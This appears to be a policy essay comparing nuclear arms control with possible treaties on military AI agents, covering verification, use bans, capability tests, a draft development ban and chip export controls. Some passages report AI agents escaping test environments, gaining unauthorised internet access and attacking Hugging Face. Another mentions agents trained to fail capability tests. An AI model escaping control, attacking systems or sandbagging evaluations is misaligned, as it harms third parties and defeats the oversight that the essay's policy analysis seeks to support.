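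The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. Banning a whole class of missile made the inspectors' work easier, because finding even one would prove a violation.

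New START, the last of these treaties, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The host country told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and they chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

Spot checks like these are much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale. If 20 of a base's 100 missiles carried an extra warhead, five random checks of one missile each would have about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one missile did, the chance would be about 5 percent. The United States could accept that risk because one hidden warhead hardly matters when both countries have more than a thousand. A single hidden AI project could matter much more, and a sampling scheme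 would probably miss it.

Moscow did sometimes cheat on a larger scale. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a 1972 treaty forbade it, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, expects China to evade any AI rules in the way it believes the Soviets evaded nuclear ones. The Krasnoyarsk case supports its fear of cheating, but it also shows that a country can detect a violation the size of a building years before it becomes dangerous.

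### The case for copying the nuclear system

Governments that expected each other to cheat still made nuclear agreements, and some lasted for decades. In *We Need AI Treaties*, the Center for Humane Technology attributes this largely to tools that let rivals check each other's promises, and it wants to build such tools for AI now. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines three types of nuclear agreement. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

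The nuclear system also seems to have slowed the spread of the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it within a decade, but more than 60 years later, nine do.

Supporters draw on different parts of this history. Sam Altman of OpenAI has often mentioned the IAEA when asked how the world might regulate AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. Others want the United States and China to imitate Cold War arms control.

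Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue against the analogy in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval republished in Russian. They accept that AI and nuclear technology are both powerful and hard to control, and that both can be used for good or harm. But they say the comparison makes the nuclear system look better than it is and hides how much harder AI would be to govern.

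### Chips, copies and companies

Nuclear controls depend on a scarce physical input. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country needs large, specialised plants to make either. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since very few factories can produce them and developers need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model. The comparison therefore works fairly well for training. It will get weaker, because the amount of plutonium the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, 8 kg, has stayed the same for decades, while better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. If that compute halved every year, then after three years developers could match today's best models under a cap set at an eighth of what those models need now.

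The comparison is much worse for finished models. Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect missing plutonium, but copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched. Spies can copy nuclear know-how too, as A. Q. Khan did when he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, but Pakistan still spent years building plants and enriching uranium. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Inspectors cannot count the copies after a leak, which is a strong reason to protect the weights beforehand.

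Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. LaRoche and Panda worry that commercial pressure makes companies move faster than governments can regulate them. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter likewise think AI laboratories can change global security before states have time to write rules. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an American president who can order a nuclear launch at least faces elections, impeachment and officers who may refuse an illegal order, while the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors.

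Private ownership makes an agreement harder, but not necessarily impossible. Private firms run many of the world's nuclear power stations, and they admit IAEA inspectors because national law obliges them to. AI companies might resist inspection more strongly, because an inspector who learned how they train their models could leak their most valuable secret to a competitor as well as to a foreign army.

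### A technology with many more uses

Most countries manage without nuclear power, which supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity. But AI is spreading into almost every industry, and few governments would accept a limit that slowed all of it. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Kahn and Horowitz argue that basing policy on the nuclear analogy raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models and draws too much attention to weapons and too little to prosperity. NIPP calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Both objections are more persuasive against a ban on capable AI in general than against a ban on one military use.

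The wider use of AI would help in one respect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology as a reward, but many poor countries could never afford a reactor. Cheap access to good medical or agricultural AI would be worth more to them, and losing it would hurt them more. The United States and China could offer such access to win support for preventing the spread of the most dangerous agents.

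### Tests, fear and loss of control

A nuclear test is hard to hide. The monitoring stations built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's tests, even though the treaty has never entered into force. Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to catch, because an army can test a new AI agent inside an ordinary building without anyone outside noticing.

Commercial models are a partial exception. The US government could test DeepSeek's model because the company had published it, whereas it had no comparable way to examine Soviet warheads. China can buy access to many American models or obtain it through intermediaries. Each government therefore knows a good deal about the other's public AI, but not about its military agents.

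LaRoche and Panda also point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn an abstract danger into political pressure. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives, so LaRoche and Panda doubt they will sustain the pressure that lasting oversight would need.

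Hiroshima may have mattered less to arms control than the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Baruch Plan failed the year after the bombing, when nobody doubted what the weapon could do, and fear of the bomb made Stalin hurry to get his own. The main agreements came only after the missile crisis, when both governments had seen how close they could come to using the weapons on each other. If AI follows that pattern, a disaster that looks like one country's victory could speed up the race, while a near miss that frightens both countries might do more for an agreement.

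The harm from AI may build up gradually rather than come as a single event. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, compares it to nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the sudden destruction of the attack itself. Gradual damage is harder to write into a treaty because no particular moment is clearly the violation.

A warhead also stays where its owner puts it. American officials use the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", a phrase quoted in War on the Rocks. OpenAI's agents failed that standard when they broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face. A government could sign an agreement on AI agents in good faith and then break it by accident, which was a much smaller worry with missiles.

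This difference makes promises harder to keep, but it could make rivals more willing to make them, because it gives them more to cooperate on than any other difference between the two technologies. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, because neither could gain from that kind of surprise. An AI agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would probably damage Chinese networks before American ones, so Beijing would have its own reasons to contain it.

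### Agreement between unequal rivals

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other whatever happened, so neither expected to win by building more missiles. Daley thinks that some of the strategic treaties rested partly on this parity, and that an AI race might lack it if the winner could keep its lead permanently. A leader that expected to do so would have no reason to let anyone monitor it. Looking at the same problem from the American side, NIPP argues that China is behind in important areas and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

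Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement than a cap on abilities, in which each country would declare large training runs in advance and both could keep developing AI. He finds this most plausible when neither country can be sure that a temporary lead will last. That seems to describe the present reasonably well, since public Chinese models are only months behind American ones. That would change if either government became convinced that AI was about to start improving itself rapidly.

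### What nuclear negotiators would carry over

*Trust, but P(verify)*, which Panda wrote with James McKeon in September 2026, describes verification as one of the few areas where the nuclear analogy is useful. Panda and McKeon think that people who work on AI often confuse the IAEA's task with that of arms control inspectors. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian, whereas arms control inspectors check whether one government is keeping its agreement with another. The inspectors' methods depend on the terms of that agreement. For example, the INF Treaty needed intrusive inspections, while the test-ban network monitors from a distance.

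An agreement on AI agents might need two kinds of verification, and an agency that is good at one could be useless at the other. If Washington and Beijing promised not to connect agents to nuclear launch systems, each would have to satisfy the other that it was complying. If they also wanted to keep third countries from training dangerous models, inspectors would have to check civilian data centres there, which is closer to the IAEA's work.

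Panda and McKeon argue that good verification should keep governments from planning for the worst case. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States had already begun a large build-up. Accurate information can also add to the danger. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is close behind sometimes makes the leader more reckless.

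Panda and McKeon advise governments to settle definitions and procedures in detail, and to do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests went unratified for years, partly because Washington doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure the force of nuclear explosions together, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts for AI, which would cost very little even if no treaty followed.

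Technical work can't solve every verification problem. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and Daley expects AI to make the politics worse. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets. Methods that protect those secrets leave some doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more access. Governments could therefore repeat the dispute over three or seven inspections, even with much better instruments.

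LaRoche and Panda argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (October 2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Putting domestic governance first is sensible, but a government that finishes its domestic rules before talking to its rival could delay those talks for a very long time.

### How well the nuclear system has worked

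Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but it is not clear how much the treaty contributed. LaRoche and Panda attribute most of the result to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes under American pressure, backed by promises of protection and threats to withdraw it. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending.

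They also say that Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, but this overstates what the strike on Iraq achieved. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its programme in secret, and UN inspectors dismantled it only after the Gulf War.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never stopped a determined government that could withstand outside pressure. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even China and France, which the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992.

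LaRoche and Panda are probably right that pressure from powerful countries did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but the treaty made that pressure more effective. It gave Washington a common rule to cite, inspectors who could report a violation, and sometimes Moscow's support. An AI agreement would depend on the same combination of pressure and treaty. The United States could press Taiwan to drop a bomb programme because Taiwan relied on American protection, but no country has comparable leverage over China or the United States.

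The treaties between the nuclear powers have fared worse. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed later that year, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the United States, China and Russia upgrading their arsenals without new restraints. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) noted that people began to look to these treaties as models for AI just as several of them were collapsing.

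*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars et al., 2026) argues that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify compliance. New START suggests that verification is necessary but not enough. Its inspectors did their job for nine years, but the treaty still collapsed when relations between the United States and Russia broke down. Years of limits and inspections are valuable even if they end, but an AI agreement should still leave the United States and China reasonably safe if it collapses in a crisis.

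China has also never signed a treaty that caps its nuclear arsenal, so the US and China lack the long experience that the US and the Soviet Union had with counting each other's missiles. Luck may also be a large part of why there has been no nuclear war since 1945. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. If the system for controlling nuclear weapons depended on luck, it would be a poor model for controlling software that acts much faster than a submarine crew.

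### Biological and chemical weapons as a better match

Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* treats artificial general intelligence as an information technology and recommends studying how governments controlled, or failed to control, earlier ones. Biological and chemical weapons resemble AI agents in some ways that nuclear weapons don't.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers microbes, which can copy themselves. A laboratory can grow a dangerous one from a tiny sample, and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapon makers, so negotiators couldn't just set a limit in kilograms. They banned microbes and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the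 United States rejected the draft. It objected partly because it thought inspections would expose business and defence secrets without catching cheats, and AI companies could make nearly the same argument.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is more encouraging. It also bans a purpose, so a company may make a chemical for plastics or medicine but not for a weapon. It adds an inspectorate that visits private factories, and chemical companies helped work out how to protect their trade secrets during visits. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in the convention's first 25 years no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

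The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best of these precedents for an agreement on AI agents, because it accepts a large civilian industry and forbids particular uses of its products. But chemical weapons were easier to ban, for two reasons. Most armies already considered them unreliable and didn't mind giving them up, whereas armies are only beginning to find out what AI agents can do. The convention also lists dangerous chemicals by name, and a chemist can identify nerve gas from a sample, but an inspector who examined only a model's weights couldn't tell whether the agent using them planned truck routes or air strikes.

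## Which agents and which uses an agreement would ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals by name, but nobody could list dangerous AI agents that way, so the effect of an agreement would depend heavily on how it defines the agents and uses it bans.

A port operator uses an AI agent to assign berths and cranes to arriving ships, order fuel, and replan when a crane breaks down. A navy buys the same software to schedule ammunition loading and the order in which its warships sail. Later, a naval officer gives the agent a map of an enemy port and asks which cranes to destroy to delay the enemy's fleet the longest. The agent is good at this because planning a port's work already requires it to predict what causes delays.

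Negotiators could forbid some of these uses, forbid any agent above a certain level of ability, or stop everyone from training better models.

### Bans on particular uses

The uses most often proposed for a ban are letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it to attack nuclear command and control, and letting it attack people without human control.

In September 2026 an American and a Chinese expert each proposed rules of this kind in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings. Melanie Sisson is a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

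According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Jiang would ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and health care. Neither government had endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

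As reported, neither proposal forbids the attacks themselves. Sisson's rule requires a human to start the attack, and an American general would meet that requirement by ordering an agent to disable China's launch communications, even if the agent worked out the rest alone. A stricter agreement would forbid all cyber operations against nuclear command. That would protect both countries better, because losing a launch network is equally alarming whether a person or a program disabled it.

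The stricter rule would also require both governments to give up more. Both countries' spies presumably want access to each other's command networks, and a spy who can read messages there can often delete them too. The governments would have to agree on which systems count as part of nuclear command. Some early-warning satellites and communication links also serve non-nuclear forces, so protecting them would put useful targets off limits in a conventional war.

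Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. An officer who approves every shot clearly has control, but one who approves 200 targets in the morning, or who can only press a stop button, might also have it, depending on the definition. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, almost any weapon with an off switch would be allowed.

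According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese teams of experts in the Brookings dialogue each wrote a glossary so that they could understand precisely what the other side meant. Governments could do the same before they negotiate, without committing themselves to anything.

Under any of these rules, the port operator could carry on as before. The navy could too, even when its agent ranks enemy cranes, as long as a person decides what to attack.

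### The UN description of an autonomous weapon

The most developed wording on attacks without human control comes from a UN group of government experts, which adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The chair's June draft covers weapons combined with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that selecting the target is the core of this definition because it separates autonomous weapons from software that only informs a human decision. The navy's agent would therefore fit the definition only if someone connected it to missiles and it could choose and strike targets by itself.

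Small changes in wording can change which systems an agreement covers. In 2025 the group's draft covered systems that "select and engage" a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, but the chair later put "identify" back in. If an officer marks every vessel in a harbour as hostile and a drone picks which ones to sink, the drone selects and engages but arguably does not identify, so a definition that requires all three might not cover it. The chair added a subparagraph to address the concern that "identify" would narrow the definition, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

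A bill in the US Congress instead covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. Read literally, the "or" means the bill would cover a missile that steers itself to a ship the pilot has chosen, since the missile engages the ship without further help. Armed forces have used such missiles for decades and would be very unlikely to give them up.

On the group's last day, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how to read the September text. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and a system's intended purpose doesn't matter. A navy could not exempt an agent on the grounds that it began as a port scheduler. Presumably it also could not exempt a system that can fire without an officer by promising to keep one in charge.

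The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets, chosen by the people planning an attack, and a category from which the system chooses. A system seems to fall outside the description if officers pick the three cranes it destroys, but falls inside if they tell it to destroy cranes and it decides which ones.

A weapon that fits the description is not automatically illegal. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair lists the measures the report sets out for such weapons. States must exercise human judgment and control to comply with the law of war, must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and should reduce risks throughout its life. The list also includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

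How much the report changes is open to interpretation. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant, direct human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The report is therefore most useful as a shared description of the weapons, which a later agreement could combine with a ban.

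### Limits set by tests

A capability limit would ban agents, no matter who uses them, if they are too good at certain tasks or can work for too long without a person. Negotiators would first have to agree on what to measure.

*Lost in Definition* (January 2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares how leading firms define AI agents. The definitions differ on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. All the firms require autonomy but disagree on what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that a customer service chatbot is a rudimentary agent. A treaty that used McKinsey's definition would cover the port's help line. A treaty that covered only agents that learn would let the navy keep its agent if it switched the learning off.

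CSIS also distinguishes three views of where agency lies, and each would lead to a different test. If agency lies in the software, testers would give the model scheduling problems and score its answers. If it lies in how a machine behaves in its surroundings, they would run the agent in a mock harbour. CSIS prefers the third view, which looks at the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules, so testers would check whether naval officers still question the agent's plans.

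CSIS proposes classifying agents by their role in an organisation's decisions, what they may start without approval, and who is responsible for the result. CSIS designed this scheme for American military buyers, but it would also help an agreement distinguish a port operator's agent from a navy's. Its weakness is that an agent's permission to act is usually a setting, which the owner can change after the agent is tested.

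Testing the software itself looks more objective. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, published one of the best-known measures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A treaty could ban agents that exceed, say, eight hours on this measure.

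The limit would depend heavily on the success rate the treaty specifies. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work and completes half of all eight-hour tasks. It would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about two and a half hours, and 99 percent of tasks that take about seven minutes. The same agent could therefore count as an eight-hour agent at a 50 percent success rate or a seven-minute agent at 99 percent.

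Chance also affects the result. If the treaty banned any agent that completes at least 10 of 20 test tasks, an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time would still be classed as legal in about one test out of eight. Using more tasks would reduce this error, but it would not help against a government that had trained its agent to fail.

Scaffolding makes the result even less certain, because the navy could give its model a better memory and more tools after testers had cleared it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which surveys 11 regulatory and industry frameworks, finds that legal definitions persistently confuse what a model can do with the design of the agent around it.

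Any fixed limit would also become outdated. METR found in 2025 that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. If that rate continued and the best model could just complete tasks at the eight-hour limit when the agreement was signed, the best model 21 months later could complete 64-hour tasks. By then, ordinary commercial agents might exceed the limit, and port operators would want to use them. The danger associated with a given test score would change too, since an agent that could break into most networks this year may fail once their owners have fixed the security holes. Negotiators would need a procedure for changing the limit, and both countries would argue over every change.

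A capability limit would treat a port operator and a navy alike if they used the same agent, because the agent would get the same score on capability tests in both places. This is an advantage if the agent is dangerous in anyone's hands, but a serious drawback if the only danger is that the navy might connect it to missiles.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit models based on their capabilities. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. By the time a test shows that a model is too capable, the weights already exist and somebody may have copied them.

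### A draft ban on development

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their November 2025 draft agreement would stop work leading to superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would run it and try to bring in every other country.

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or do anything that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats anyone who breaks its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. Article II also defines AI so broadly that Scher and colleagues admit the definition may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers.

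Under Article III, a council makes the main decisions. Its first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. A technical body advises the council and can change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either country could therefore block a lower limit even if better methods had made the old one unsafe.

Article IV sets the training limits, which it counts in FLOP, single arithmetic operations.

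| Amount of training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned |

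These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Members could keep running those models but could not improve them much.

Article V would require members, within 120 days, to register every chip cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is. Article VI extends supervision to chip factories.

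Article VII requires continuous checks on what the chips in declared facilities are used for. Owners must switch off any chips that can't be shown to be doing permitted work. Running an existing model would be allowed, since the checks are meant to catch prohibited training.

Article VIII restricts research, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. It covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not even teach or publish the banned research. Research for a particular purpose, such as diagnosing disease or building robots for specific tasks, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general. Later articles cover inspections, disputes and action against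 violators.

None of these rules on training, chips and research bans a military use. Armies could keep their data centres and the models they already run, and Article VII allows lighter checks on sensitive sites, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. These allowances make the draft easier for generals to accept, but checks would be weakest at some of the sites where the other side would most suspect a secret project.

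The port operator and the navy could both keep their agent and adapt it to some extent. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If the agent's model has 100 billion weights, training it on a billion tokens of port records would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which needs no approval. Training it on a hundred billion tokens would need approval, and training it on a trillion would exceed the limit on older models. Although the treaty is meant to stop AI from advancing, the navy could therefore still improve its targeting somewhat.

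### How long sixteen chips would take

The draft's two main numbers, the registration threshold and the training limit, depend on each other. Owners would not have to register clusters of up to 16 H100s, so a cluster of that size should be too slow to reach the training limit in secret.

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a common number format. Sixteen can perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ a second, so they would need about 63 million seconds, or two years, to perform 10²⁴. Real training rarely uses more than half of a chip's capacity, but newer methods use a simpler format, FP8, in which the chip is twice as fast. These two effects cancel out, and Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years. The table uses the same assumptions and ignores the extra losses in large clusters.

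| Cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

The registration rule protects the main limit reasonably well. An unregistered cluster would need two years to break it, which is a long time to keep a secret, and the resulting model would be outdated. The limit on older models is much less secure, because an unregistered cluster could break it in 73 days. Someone could give a good open-weight model substantial extra training in hacking before any inspector had a reason to visit. A large registered data centre (bottom row) could break the main limit in an afternoon, so registering it would achieve little without constant supervision.

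Without the research ban, the figures would also soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in just over four years 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now, and 16 unregistered chips could complete that training in a week. This is their best argument for restricting research, which is otherwise the hardest part of the draft to defend.

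Part of the draft is already dated. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so it made sense to control training and let those models run. A year later, Amodei was warning about recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a government could use permitted models to do banned research in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that if existing models were dangerous, an agreement would also have to control their use, which would be more invasive.

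### What each country could still do

| | Ban on particular uses | Limit set by tests | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would prevent | The most dangerous decisions and attacks, while governments comply | The use of agents above the limit, if tests find them | Much more capable new models |
| What it would cost | Some military options | Useful civilian agents above the limit | Most progress in general AI, some research freedom and some secrecy |
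| What armed forces could still do | Use any agent for planning, supply and advice | Use weaker agents for anything, including weapons | Use existing models for anything, including weapons |
| What the port operator could still do | Everything | Use its agent if the score is low enough | Use its agent but not get a much better one |

A use ban would be the easiest of the three to sign because it would barely affect the competition between the United States and China. American companies could keep building the best models, and China could put agents into its factories and offices.

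A capability limit would be hard to set fairly because the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. A limit between the two would at first restrict only the United States. A limit above both would restrict neither country until the models improved, and American companies would reach it first. China would therefore have reason to ask for a low limit, and the United States for a high one.

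The United States and China would give up different things under the development ban. American laboratories have far more computing power than Chinese ones, and a cap would make much of it useless for training. China would have to stop improving its AI chips, although it is trying to replace foreign ones, and would be left with somewhat weaker models than the United States already has. In return, it would get easier access to other members' chips, since the draft presumes approval for such sales. Beijing would have to trust that this supply would last, which would be hard after years of export controls.

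### Too broad in peace, too weak in war

One objection to a development ban is that it would restrict nearly everyone to stop a few dangerous projects. The port operator would have to do without a better planner even though its cranes are not dangerous. Hospitals, schools and factories would also go without better tools, because many special-purpose tools are built on general models. Governments would have to monitor researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse some of these powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

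That reasoning is strong for superintelligence but much weaker for the military agents of 2026. A development ban would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because ordinary existing software was enough to produce it. A country that mainly fears an accidental clash between warships would give up a great deal under such a ban and get little protection.

Supporters of a development ban can reply that a use ban lasts only until a country badly wants to break it. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first bringing the crews to safety. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. It already had the submarines, so it needed only a new order. The change could be even easier with AI agents, because a navy would only have to let its agent send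 targets straight to the missiles.

Some use bans have survived a war, though. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its possession. Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. They feared retaliation, and gas was hard to use and seldom offered a decisive advantage. Japan did use it in China, which could not retaliate with gas.

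By that standard, a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons has a fairly good chance of lasting. A leader gains little by handing over the decision, and a mistake could destroy the country. The main reason to hand it over would be fear that a first strike might kill everyone with the authority to respond. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s, and built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching its missiles after such a strike.

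A ban on autonomous attacks against ordinary military targets looks much more like the submarine rules. Jamming a drone's radio link makes it useless if it must wait for a person's approval, but not if it can choose its own target. The army with the stricter rules would lose more drones and perhaps more soldiers, and its commanders would soon ask for an exception.

A government at war could abandon a development ban too, but it would then need months to train and test a much better model. Negotiators could build some of that delay into a use ban by requiring that weapons have no data link to the agent. Engineers would then have to design, install and test a link before a planning agent could fire the navy's missiles, whereas a frightened commander could unblock an existing link in a minute by changing a software setting.

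## Controlling access to chips, models and services

A ban on using AI agents in certain ways binds only the governments that accept it. Keeping agents from everyone else requires withholding something the agents need to run. An agent needs either a model's weights and chips to run them on, or an account with a company that runs the model as a service.

Export controls on chips can slow a government that wants to train its own frontier model or run hundreds of thousands of agents, because both require many chips. A criminal gang that wants one good hacking agent needs only a few, so only control over model weights and accounts could stop it.

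### Chipmaking machines and factories

Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine is about the size of a bus and depends on ASML for parts and servicing. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. Blocking sales works unusually well here because there is only one seller and the machine is very hard to copy.

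Export controls on chipmaking machines still have small gaps. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced chips by passing each wafer several times through older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made working chips.

A Chinese company can also design a chip and have a foreign factory make it, perhaps through a front company. American rules therefore require factories to presume an advanced chip is for an AI data centre unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, reduced the ways to overcome that presumption. This also affects friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and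 face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Chips sold to China

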